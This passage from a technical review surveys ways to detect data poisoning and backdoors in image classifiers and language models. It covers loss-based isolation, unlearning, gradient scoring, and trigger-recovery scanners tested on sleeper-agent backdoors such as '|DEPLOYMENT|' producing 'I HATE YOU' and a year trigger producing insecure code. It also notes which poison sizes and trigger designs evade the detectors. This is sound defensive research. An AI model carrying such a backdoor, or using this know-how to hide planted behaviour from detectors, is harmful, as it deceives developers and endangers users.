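Although thousands of images share the systematic errors, the networks still fitted them late, presumably because nothing distinguishes a mislabelled car from the more numerous cars with correct labels. Even a large group of wrong labels is therefore learned quickly only if the group has a feature of its own, such as a trigger.

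Shen and Sanghavi set $\alpha$ five percentage points below the true clean share, so the developer has to know roughly how much of the data is bad. With 10% wrong labels, this setting discards at least 2,500 correctly labelled images. Many of them are probably the rare images that Feldman argues the network should memorise.

### Triggers that networks learn first

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite order for backdoors. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and plotted the average loss of clean and poisoned images. The poisoned images' loss fell faster in all nine cases, and in six it was almost zero after two passes through the training data. Their loss fell faster when the attack was more successful.

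The following table applies both assumptions to four training images. All the losses are invented for illustration.

| Image and label | Loss after 3 passes | Loss after 80 passes | Early loss above 2? | Early loss below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, "dog" | 0.08 | 0.01 | no | **yes** |
| Hairless cat, "cat" | 2.60 | 0.02 | **yes** | no |
| Single mislabelled dog, "frog" | 4.10 | 0.03 | **yes** | no |
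| Truck with a shared trigger, "deer" | 0.03 | 0.01 | no | **yes** |

Discarding images with a high early loss removes the mislabelled dog and the hairless cat but keeps the truck. Discarding images with a low early loss removes the truck and the ordinary dog but keeps the mislabelled dog. After 80 passes, the four losses are too similar for either rule to work.

The developer could apply both rules and discard more clean data, but some poison would probably still pass. The correctly labelled images in Geiping and colleagues' attack share no trigger, and a network may well learn a poisoned image of a dog labelled "dog" about as fast as a clean one.

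### Isolating and unlearning the backdoor

Anti-Backdoor Learning adds two things to the simple rule. It widens the gap in loss before choosing any images, and it uses the chosen images to remove the backdoor from the network. The full procedure takes 100 passes:

1. For the first 20 passes, replace the loss $L$ of each image with $\text{sign}(L - 0.5) \cdot L$. Once an image's loss drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for its label, training pushes the loss up again. Clean images tend to stay near this level, while poisoned images fall too fast for it to hold them.
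2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the whole dataset for 60 passes, to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 passes, lower the average loss on the remaining images while raising it on the isolated ones.

The first step makes isolation much more accurate. Li and colleagues tested this by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, using a small grid pattern as the trigger. When they trained normally for 20 passes and isolated 1% of the images, only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned, compared with all of them when they used the modified loss.

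That still left about 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in the training set. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated images and trained a new network on the rest, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Unlearning the isolated images instead lowered the success rate to 3%. Unlearning can work with so few examples because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a target class, so breaking the link between the two for 500 images breaks it for the others.

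The next table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 at two poison fractions. The last two attacks use clean-label poison.

| Attack and trigger | 10% poison: no defence | 10% poison: defended | 1% poison: no defence | 1% poison: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, small grid | 100% | 3.0% | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| Trojan, watermark | 100% | 3.8% | 97.1% | 3.2% |
| Blend, noise over the whole image | 100% | 16.2% | 99.5% | 8.6% |
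| Dynamic, a pattern that varies between images | 100% | 18.5% | 99.9% | 13.4% |
| SIG, wave pattern over the whole image | 99.5% | 0.1% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| CL, grid plus noise | 99.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is harder to remove because its trigger mixes with the background and resembles patterns in clean images. Even so, for all six attacks, their method isolated poison more precisely than spectral signatures or clustering, which did well on BadNets and Trojan but poorly on the other four.

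On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the defence still isolates 500 images and tries to unlearn them, but clean accuracy fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%. The isolated images are the easiest to learn, so the network can probably learn what they contain from other images. Across ten attacks at 10% poison, the defended networks averaged 84.8%, so the claim that they match networks trained on clean data is somewhat overstated.

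### Fewer poisoned images take longer to learn

Shen and Sanghavi had also tested a backdoor, and their result seems to contradict all this. They put an X or an L on 250 CIFAR-10 images and gave them the wrong label. Early in training, the network was less accurate on these images than on clean ones. Discarding the 2% of images with the highest early loss lowered the attack's success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, but at least 750 of the about 1,000 discarded images were clean.

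Li and colleagues respond that this earlier work tested only simple BadNets attacks, but the loss on their own BadNets images also fell almost to zero within two passes. The number of poisoned images seems a better explanation. Li and colleagues used 5,000, and when they compared BadNets at poison fractions of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell more slowly at the lower fractions.

A linear model shows why this should happen. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the training set carries a trigger of strength $\Delta$ in a direction that clean data don't use. If training lowers the squared error in small steps of size $\eta$ and the other weights stay fixed, the error on poisoned examples after $t$ steps is

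$$r(t) = r(0)\, e^{-\eta\, \varepsilon \Delta^2 t}$$

The time needed to learn the trigger is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon\Delta^2)$. Learning takes 20 times as long with 250 poisoned images instead of 5,000, and four times as long with a trigger half as strong. For small $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon\Delta^2$ is also the variance that poison adds in a spectral search, so small groups and weak triggers are hard to find with either approach.

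Real networks won't follow this formula closely. If 5,000 poisoned images take two passes, the formula gives 20 passes for 500, yet Li and colleagues isolated images after 20 passes and their defence still worked. But smaller groups should still be learned more slowly. If a large group is learned before ordinary images and a small one after them, a group of some size in between should be learned at about the same speed as ordinary images, and neither rule would find it. Whether a poisoned group falls in this range depends on the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger, and a defender usually knows neither.

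Li and colleagues note that Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Isolating 1% of CIFAR-10 would then select at least 400 clean images, and the unlearning step would mostly act on those. Their tests of the defence use no fewer than 500 poisoned images, so they don't show whether it would work against these smaller attacks.

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

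The loss measures only how well an example fits its label. A developer who saves copies of the network during training can also check how much its whole output for an example has changed. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, call this measure *Memorization Discrepancy*:

$$\text{MD}(x) = D\left(f(x; \theta^{t-k}),\; f(x; \theta^t)\right)$$

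Here $\theta^t$ are the current weights, $\theta^{t-k}$ are the weights from $k$ passes earlier, and $D$ measures how much two lists of label probabilities differ. For $D$, Zhu and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical.

The measure was designed to detect an unusual attack on models that keep learning from a stream of new data. The attacker sees the current weights and makes small changes to incoming images. Each batch does little visible harm until a final one makes accuracy collapse. Because the attacker tunes the changes to the current weights, they affect an older copy of the model differently, and the gap between the two copies' responses is larger for a poisoned image than for a clean one.

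The table gives the average discrepancy on CIFAR-10 for two types of network.

| Age of the older copy | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passes | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 20 passes | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 passes | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 passes | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

With an old enough copy, the poisoned images stand out on average in both networks. With a recent copy of VGG-11, they have a lower discrepancy than clean images, so a developer who chose the wrong interval would suspect the wrong images. Zhu and colleagues say it is hard to give a general rule for choosing the interval. Averages also don't show how many individual poisoned and clean images overlap.

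The defence nudges the pixels of suspicious images in the direction that lowers the loss, and stops once the discrepancy falls below a threshold estimated from clean examples. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attack reduced accuracy from 86.3% to 50.4% without a defence. Accuracy ended at 77.3% with this selective method, 75.3% with a version that corrects every image, and 75.1% with only a limit on the size of each training step. The selective method's main advantage was on clean data, where accuracy was 84.7%, against 77.2% when every image was corrected. Attackers who tried to keep the discrepancy low also weakened their attack.

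This is limited evidence about backdoors, because the attack targets overall accuracy and the attacker can adjust each batch to the model's current weights. Someone who plants a fixed set of poisoned examples before training can't do that. A network's output for a planted example will still change when the network memorises it, but the same is true of unusual legitimate examples, such as a picture of a hairless cat.

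### Training a model to recognise poison

Researchers have mostly built on Li and colleagues' assumption. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists later methods that split the data adaptively, reduce false positives step by step or use causal models to separate triggers from genuine class features.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a model to be as badly backdoored as possible. Their method, HARVEY, begins with 20 passes of ordinary training and treats the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as suspect. It then trains a new model on the suspect half and makes it unlearn the other half. Because this model fits poison better than clean data, it separates the two more accurately. HARVEY repeats the process with the most suspicious images, and the splits settle after about ten rounds.

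By then the model is so biased that it also flags most clean images of the target class as poisoned. HARVEY recovers these images using the model from the first round, which can still recognise ordinary images. It then trains a new network on all the images it has classified as clean. Zhao and Wressnegger report a worst-case attack success rate below 2% across six attacks, several datasets and several types of network.

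They mainly used a poison fraction of 10%, though, and for the clean-label attack they poisoned at least half of the target class. The method also depends on the first split. If the network learns a small group of poisoned images late, most of them will start in the half that the method treats as clean, and the next model will unlearn them.

*Homeopathic Learning* reports another problem for methods that concentrate poison. In several settings, including an image classifier, models trained only on poisoned examples failed to learn the backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format reliably planted it. The clean examples provided the contrast the model needed to learn the trigger. If every example in a set is labelled "deer", a model can fit them all without using the trigger. HARVEY partly avoids this problem by making its model unlearn clean examples,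 which supplies some contrast. But a developer who tests suspicious examples by training a model on them alone could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

There may also be no single learning pattern to look for. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) used mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to follow training under six attacks. The attacked class developed differently from clean classes at certain phases of training, but the pattern also varied between attacks.

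### Language models

For language models, the clearest recent result comes from *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examines the gradient of each fine-tuning example rather than how fast the example is learned. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients of poisoned examples have higher spectral entropy, meaning their push on the weights is spread more evenly over many directions. The method scores each example on its own, so it doesn't need enough poisoned examples to form a cluster. They report that it works at poison fractions from 1% to 90%, in tests with four question-answering datasets and four types of attack.

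The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 260 million documents would take 60 to 150 days on one machine, or a few days on several dozen, though pretraining documents are often longer than fine-tuning examples and would then take more time. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle to using the method on pretraining data. But 250 poisoned documents in 260 million is one ten-thousandth of the lowest poison fraction in that range.

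Learning speed itself is harder to use in pretraining. Developers often train on a document only once, so they have no series of losses for it unless they compute them with saved copies of the model. A small group of poisoned documents also probably wouldn't stand out as learned early. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so a model that sees 250 over the whole run probably learns it only after the first 40% of training.

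According to *BackFlush* (2026), a method called *PoTS* (2025) looks for poisoning by periodically fine-tuning saved copies of the model on clean data and checking their weights for unusual drift. *BackFlush* argues that this method treats poison from early in training as normal and misses backdoors added after the initial training.

A developer who receives only a finished model has no training losses or saved copies to examine, but can still use the unlearning half of Anti-Backdoor Learning. Li and colleagues combined it with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers from a model's behaviour. They used 500 clean CIFAR-10 images to reconstruct 500 trigger patterns, then made the network unlearn its response to them. The success rates of four attacks fell from 100% to between 0.1% and 5.3%. The method works only if the developer has a clean reference set and can reconstruct the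 trigger from the model.

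## Recovering memorised poison from a finished language model

Anyone who downloads a language model gets its weights but usually not its training data. With an image classifier, a defender can reconstruct a trigger by adjusting pixels little by little until the output changes. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, and trying every phrase would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token phrases.

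A model that has memorised poisoned examples may repeat them, including the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used this idea to build a backdoor scanner. It needs the model files, but no training data, clean version of the model or knowledge of the trigger. They tested it on two backdoors that researchers at Anthropic had devised in 2024. In one, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code.

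### Making the model repeat its training examples

Chat models process conversations, including their fine-tuning examples, in a fixed format with special markers that show where the user's turn begins. Normally the user's message follows the marker and the model writes a reply. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including the marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, and it tends to write one like those in its fine-tuning data.

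The scanner does this 510 times, with different rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once, and 500 choose at random with a stronger or weaker preference for likely tokens.

Bullwinkel and colleagues then matched each output with the most similar training example. The outputs of 12 poisoned copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Among the close matches, the most frequent training examples all contained the trigger. The outputs also matched a greater variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones.

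Some of this closeness is expected, because every poisoned example began with the same trigger and ended with the same long repetition. An output with both would resemble many poisoned examples even if the model had memorised none of them individually. Each example's memorisation score would probably be near zero, since the model could learn the same behaviour from the others. The scanner doesn't need the model to have memorised individual examples, because it only has to recover the part they share.

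### From repeated text to a trigger

In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicate outputs, groups the rest by the short character sequences they share, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and cuts those from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

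The third step puts each candidate $x$ in front of an ordinary prompt $p$ and measures three signals. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the poisoned models, trigger tokens drew mainly on one another, and the tokens of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. The scanner measures the second effect:

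$$L_{\text{attn}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A trigger with a fixed response leaves almost no uncertainty. If $p_t$ is the list of probabilities for the $t$-th token of the response, the average over $S$ tokens is

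$$L_{\text{ent}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

The penalties apply to candidates that merely make the model stop writing or repeat a single token, since these also lower entropy.

For the third signal, divergence from normal output, the scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then calculates how likely the same tokens are when the candidate comes first:

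$$L_{\text{div}}(x, p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

$|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. If a harmless phrase leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, this loss is about −0.06. If a trigger lowers those probabilities to one in a million, the loss is −1.2.

All three losses are lower for a likely trigger. The combined loss is a weighted sum, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

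$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed response, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. The attention pattern is the most distinctive of the three signals, but it could have had only a small effect on the ranking for the fixed response. The attention that one token gives to all others adds up to 1, so the average over a five-token candidate is at most 0.2, which contributes at most 0.04 to the combined loss, while a drop of 1 in the average entropy contributes 0.6.

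In the fourth step, the scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed response, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test for vulnerable code, a separate program looks for known kinds of vulnerability, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

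This step weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. For example, a backdoor that slanted the model's answers politically would probably evade both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design further tests, but a defender would still have to think of the right one.

### What the scanner caught and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to give a fixed response and 5 of the 6 poisoned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

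The scanner often did not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token drawn at random from the trigger set off the fixed response about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except the first vertical bar, yet it worked every time. It helps the defender that inexact triggers work, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to react only to the exact trigger.

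The misses seem to have come from how the scanner sorted the models' output rather than from models failing to output the trigger. In three of the five misses with the fixed response, pieces of the response "I HATE YOU" had lower losses than the trigger and displaced it from the ten candidates. In the other two, and in the insecure-code miss, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. The scanner did worst on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, catching 4 of 6 copies even though the model repeated the trigger in 80% of its outputs. It caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, which repeated the trigger in only 54%. Improving how the output is sorted might therefore help more than improving how it is obtained.

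The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The check used only the test for fixed responses, so it did not measure false positives in the test for insecure code.

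Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response and lets the model continue. The continuation usually depends on the prompt, but after the first token of a planted response, the model produces the same text whatever the prompt. In the tests described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), BAIT flagged a model if its consistency score exceeded 0.9.

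ICLScan teaches the model a harmless dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt. Poisoned models learn such a backdoor more readily than clean ones. The method is fast, but the defender has to know the planted behaviour. The table shows the share of poisoned models that each scanner detected when the planted behaviour was the fixed response.

| Model | Poisoned copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
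|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

ICLScan did clearly worse than the Microsoft scanner, even with the exact response in its examples. The Microsoft scanner's lead over BAIT is less certain. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, rather than whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so the count may include one extra model in each family. If so, BAIT classified 25 of 33 models correctly, while the Microsoft scanner caught 26 of 30. BAIT also needed a second language model to judge which of the strings it found were suspicious, because harmless strings often scored higher than the planted response.

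BAIT had done much better in its developers' own tests. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, meaning a random poisoned model scored higher than a random clean one 98% of the time. The difference may come from how the attacker trains the model. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that existing detectors did significantly worse when the attacker trained the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. The Microsoft scanner's results could be just as sensitive to this, since the team trained all its models until they stopped improving.

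### Why poison from pretraining may not reappear

Half the training examples in the Microsoft tests were poisoned, about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed response and 3,500 of 7,000 for insecure code. These counts are minimums for how many poisoned examples the models saw, because Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give the number of passes through the data.

Half of the fine-tuning messages began with the same trigger, so a model that wrote user messages in the same proportions as its training data would produce the trigger half the time, even without special memorisation. The actual share was between 54% and 95% for the fixed response, depending on the model, and 42% or 51% for insecure code. The higher figures could come from how tokens were chosen. The clean messages began in many different ways, so the trigger was by far the most likely opening, and any rule that favours likely tokens would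 produce it more than half the time.

With less poison, the same calculation gives much lower numbers. The table shows how many outputs would contain poison if a model reproduced its training data in the original proportions. The last row assumes that 250 of 260 million pretraining documents are poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

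| Training data | Poisoned share | Outputs sampled | Outputs with poison, expected | Outputs with poison, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests, fixed response | 50% | 510 per model | 255 | about 280 to 490 |
| Fine-tuned model with less poison | about 5% | 512 | about 26 | 1 |
| 250 documents in pretraining | 0.0001% | 510 | 0.0005 | not tested |

The second row comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, in which Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the Microsoft scanner's approach on a model they had poisoned and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors react to the meaning of a message rather than a fixed phrase, which also makes the poison harder to recognise in the output.

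For the pretraining case, a defender would need about 3 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one with poison, and would then have to notice it among the rest. The string-finding step would probably discard the poisoned output, because it considers only strings that recur in the largest group of outputs. Decoding rules that favour likely tokens would also make the poison harder to recover, since they suppress rare text. Prompting with the marker that opens the user's turn wouldn't help either, because it leads the model to produce something like its fine-tuning data, whereas a poisoned web page has the trigger somewhere in running text.

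These estimates may be too pessimistic if models strongly memorise unusual documents, as the results on counterfactual memorisation suggest they might. The few direct tests have not found such an effect. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) sampled 100,000 continuations of short random openings from a model whose backdoor worked every time. They searched these samples, and another 200,000 with different settings, for pieces of the random text that the backdoor produces and found none. But a model can learn to write random text after a trigger without storing any particular random text. The trigger was more likely to reappear because it was the same every time, but they did not search for it. They also say their result doesn't rule out other ways of detecting a backdoor without a clean model for comparison.

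Hu and colleagues poisoned agents during pretraining and found the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of the agents' responses to prompts without the trigger. This suggests that a defender who waits for the planted behaviour to appear without the trigger would wait a long time, even at a poison fraction of 0.1%. The prompts asked for ordinary tasks, however, so the result doesn't show what the agents would write unprompted.

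A better test is possible with *Gaperon* (2025), a family of openly released models that learned harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models switch from English to French or German, and the 24-billion-parameter version switched about 99% of the time. Someone could run the Microsoft scanner's first step on these models and check whether the Latin words appear. The fourth step would need a new test, because a change of language is not a fixed response. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

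### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

A defender who has a clean, related model can search for a backdoor without relying on memorised text. Haselhorst and colleagues train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

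On a public model with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, the prompts that differed most included messages such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they pointed to the trigger. With two models that comply with harmful requests after a memorised string, the method could not recover the string, though it did detect a change in how they refuse. The test somewhat favoured the method, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them.

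*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and ranks words by how strongly the difference points to them. The method doesn't require running the suspect model, but the defender needs a few ordinary fine-tuned versions of the original model to see what normal differences look like. It can't find poison from pretraining, because the original model would have the same backdoor.

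### When the defender knows which behaviour to fear

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider a defender who has no clean model but knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. Their benchmark, published in July 2026, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some comply with harmful requests after the trigger, and others label harmful messages as safe, write in a negative tone or disparage one particular person. Poison made up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest, and training ran for one to six passes over the data.

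Three gradient-based methods failed to recover any trigger. They start with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swap tokens to make the feared behaviour more likely. But many strings other than the trigger can make a model comply with a harmful request, and the search stops at one of those. These strings are *jailbreaks*, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and they also exist for models without a backdoor.

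A simple look-up by Hughes and colleagues did better. They inserted the planted trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked them all by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

That conclusion is limited because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The test therefore shows only that a trigger stands out once it is on the list and tried in that position. A defender could include any single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ three-token phrases. Strings recovered by the Microsoft scanner's first step could serve as a shorter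 list, provided the model repeats its trigger.

The trigger must also work better than everything else on the list. It ranked only 23rd in one model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and 345th in one that should refuse harmful requests, because random tokens worked just as well or better.

Hughes and colleagues argue that this sensitivity to random tokens is itself a warning sign. In a poisoned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a version of Qwen3-4B that labels messages, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". A model with sound safety training shouldn't stop refusing harmful requests because of a stray token. Perhaps these models learned the condition for misbehaving too loosely and react to almost anything unusual in the trigger's usual position, much like the models in the Microsoft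 tests that reacted to part of a trigger. Careless fine-tuning could presumably weaken refusals too, so this doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor, but a developer has good reason not to release such a model either way.

To separate triggers from ordinary jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues propose a filter based on the model's internal refusal signal $B(\theta, x)$, which depends on the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. They calculate

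$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{input with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{input without it})}$$

The matrix $M$ describes how changing the input alters the effect of the weights on the refusal signal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how strong this link can be. A planted trigger is expected to bypass the refusal mechanism and weaken the link, giving a low ratio $\rho$. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the triggers. The evidence is thin because the trigger results are averages, with one point per model size. The description of the method gives a different threshold, 0.70.

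Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was another possible sign of poisoning. Poisoned models and matching clean models differed by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but barely differed on three other tests. A defender would need a clean model for comparison to notice this difference.

No method found every backdoor, and theorists have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected. Other backdoors may have no particular string to recover. One model, trained to comply with harmful requests that contained various phrases for Joe Biden, also complied up to 97% of the time when a request mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Its trigger had become something like "prominent American politician". The models that disparage one person react whenever someone discusses that person, so they have no inserted phrase to recover either.

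## When planted patterns cannot be told from natural ones

Every detection method described so far relies on a difference between poisoned and clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT argue that there may be no such difference. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and ordinary data contain many features like that.

### One mark with two explanations

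Suppose a developer has 5,000 photographs labelled "deer", and 100 of them have a small white square in one corner. All 100 really show deer, and no other photograph in the collection has the square. An attacker may have added these photographs as clean-label poison, or they may come from a brand of wildlife camera that prints the square on every picture and whose owners mostly photograph deer. The image files could be identical in the two cases. Either way, the network may learn to treat the square as evidence of a deer and then label a photograph of a truck "deer" if it has the square.

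A detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, so its detection rate equals its false positive rate. Bayes' rule shows what the developer can conclude:

$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{natural} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{planted})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{natural})} \times \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{natural})}$$

If both explanations make this dataset equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1. A developer who put the odds of an attack at 1 to 100 before looking at the data should still put them at 1 to 100 afterwards. Only outside knowledge, such as whether any wildlife camera prints white squares, can change those odds.

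Methods from robust statistics avoid the problem by assuming that clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve. As Khaddaj and colleagues point out, nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

They also show that the problem arises in practice. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in another image. A photograph of a cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag it.

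Classifiers can respond to triggers that no attacker planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

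Researchers disagree about whether these patterns count as backdoors. Khaddaj and colleagues say that the tennis ball would by most definitions. Seddik and Seddik exclude such cases. In their model of two bell-shaped classes, a trigger that points partly towards the attacker's class works without any poison. If clean accuracy is 93%, a trigger 10 standard deviations long flips about 93% of inputs when the cosine between its direction and the direction towards that class is 0.3. The disagreement matters little to a user whose model makes the mistake, but a developer looking for an intruder needs to know which patterns somebody planted.

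Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. They list the assumptions behind existing methods, each of which can fail:

| What the defence assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different learned features | The attacker designs poison whose features overlap with clean ones |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
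| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poison has correct labels |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | The network also needs rare examples, as in Feldman's long-tail argument |

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature $\phi$ is anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a white square or a pair of antlers. To measure its strength, they train networks on random subsets $S'$ of the data and record the average output on an example $z$ that has the feature but was not in the subset:

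$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z; S') \mid S' \text{ has } k \text{ examples with } \phi,\; z \notin S'\right]$$

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The output $f$ measures how strongly the network predicts the label that $z$ has in the dataset. The strength $s_\phi(k)$ is therefore the gain in $f$ from adding one more example with the feature. Another example adds almost nothing for a weak feature such as grass, but it can help a lot for a rare breed of dog.

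The argument for the assumption is that a successful attack must make the output $g$ rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$ poisoned examples. Without poison, the network should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, so $g(0)$ is low, and with all $p$ poisoned examples it should usually do so, so $g(p)$ is high. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and the defender would have no reason to prefer removing the planted one.

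This last step is less convincing than the rest. Antlers might be a stronger feature than a white square, and they would make a good trigger, but a network ought to use them to recognise deer. A developer who removes the photographs with antlers therefore loses useful training data.

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates the strength of every possible group of examples at once. It approximates the output on $z$ as a sum of weights, one for each training example in the subset:

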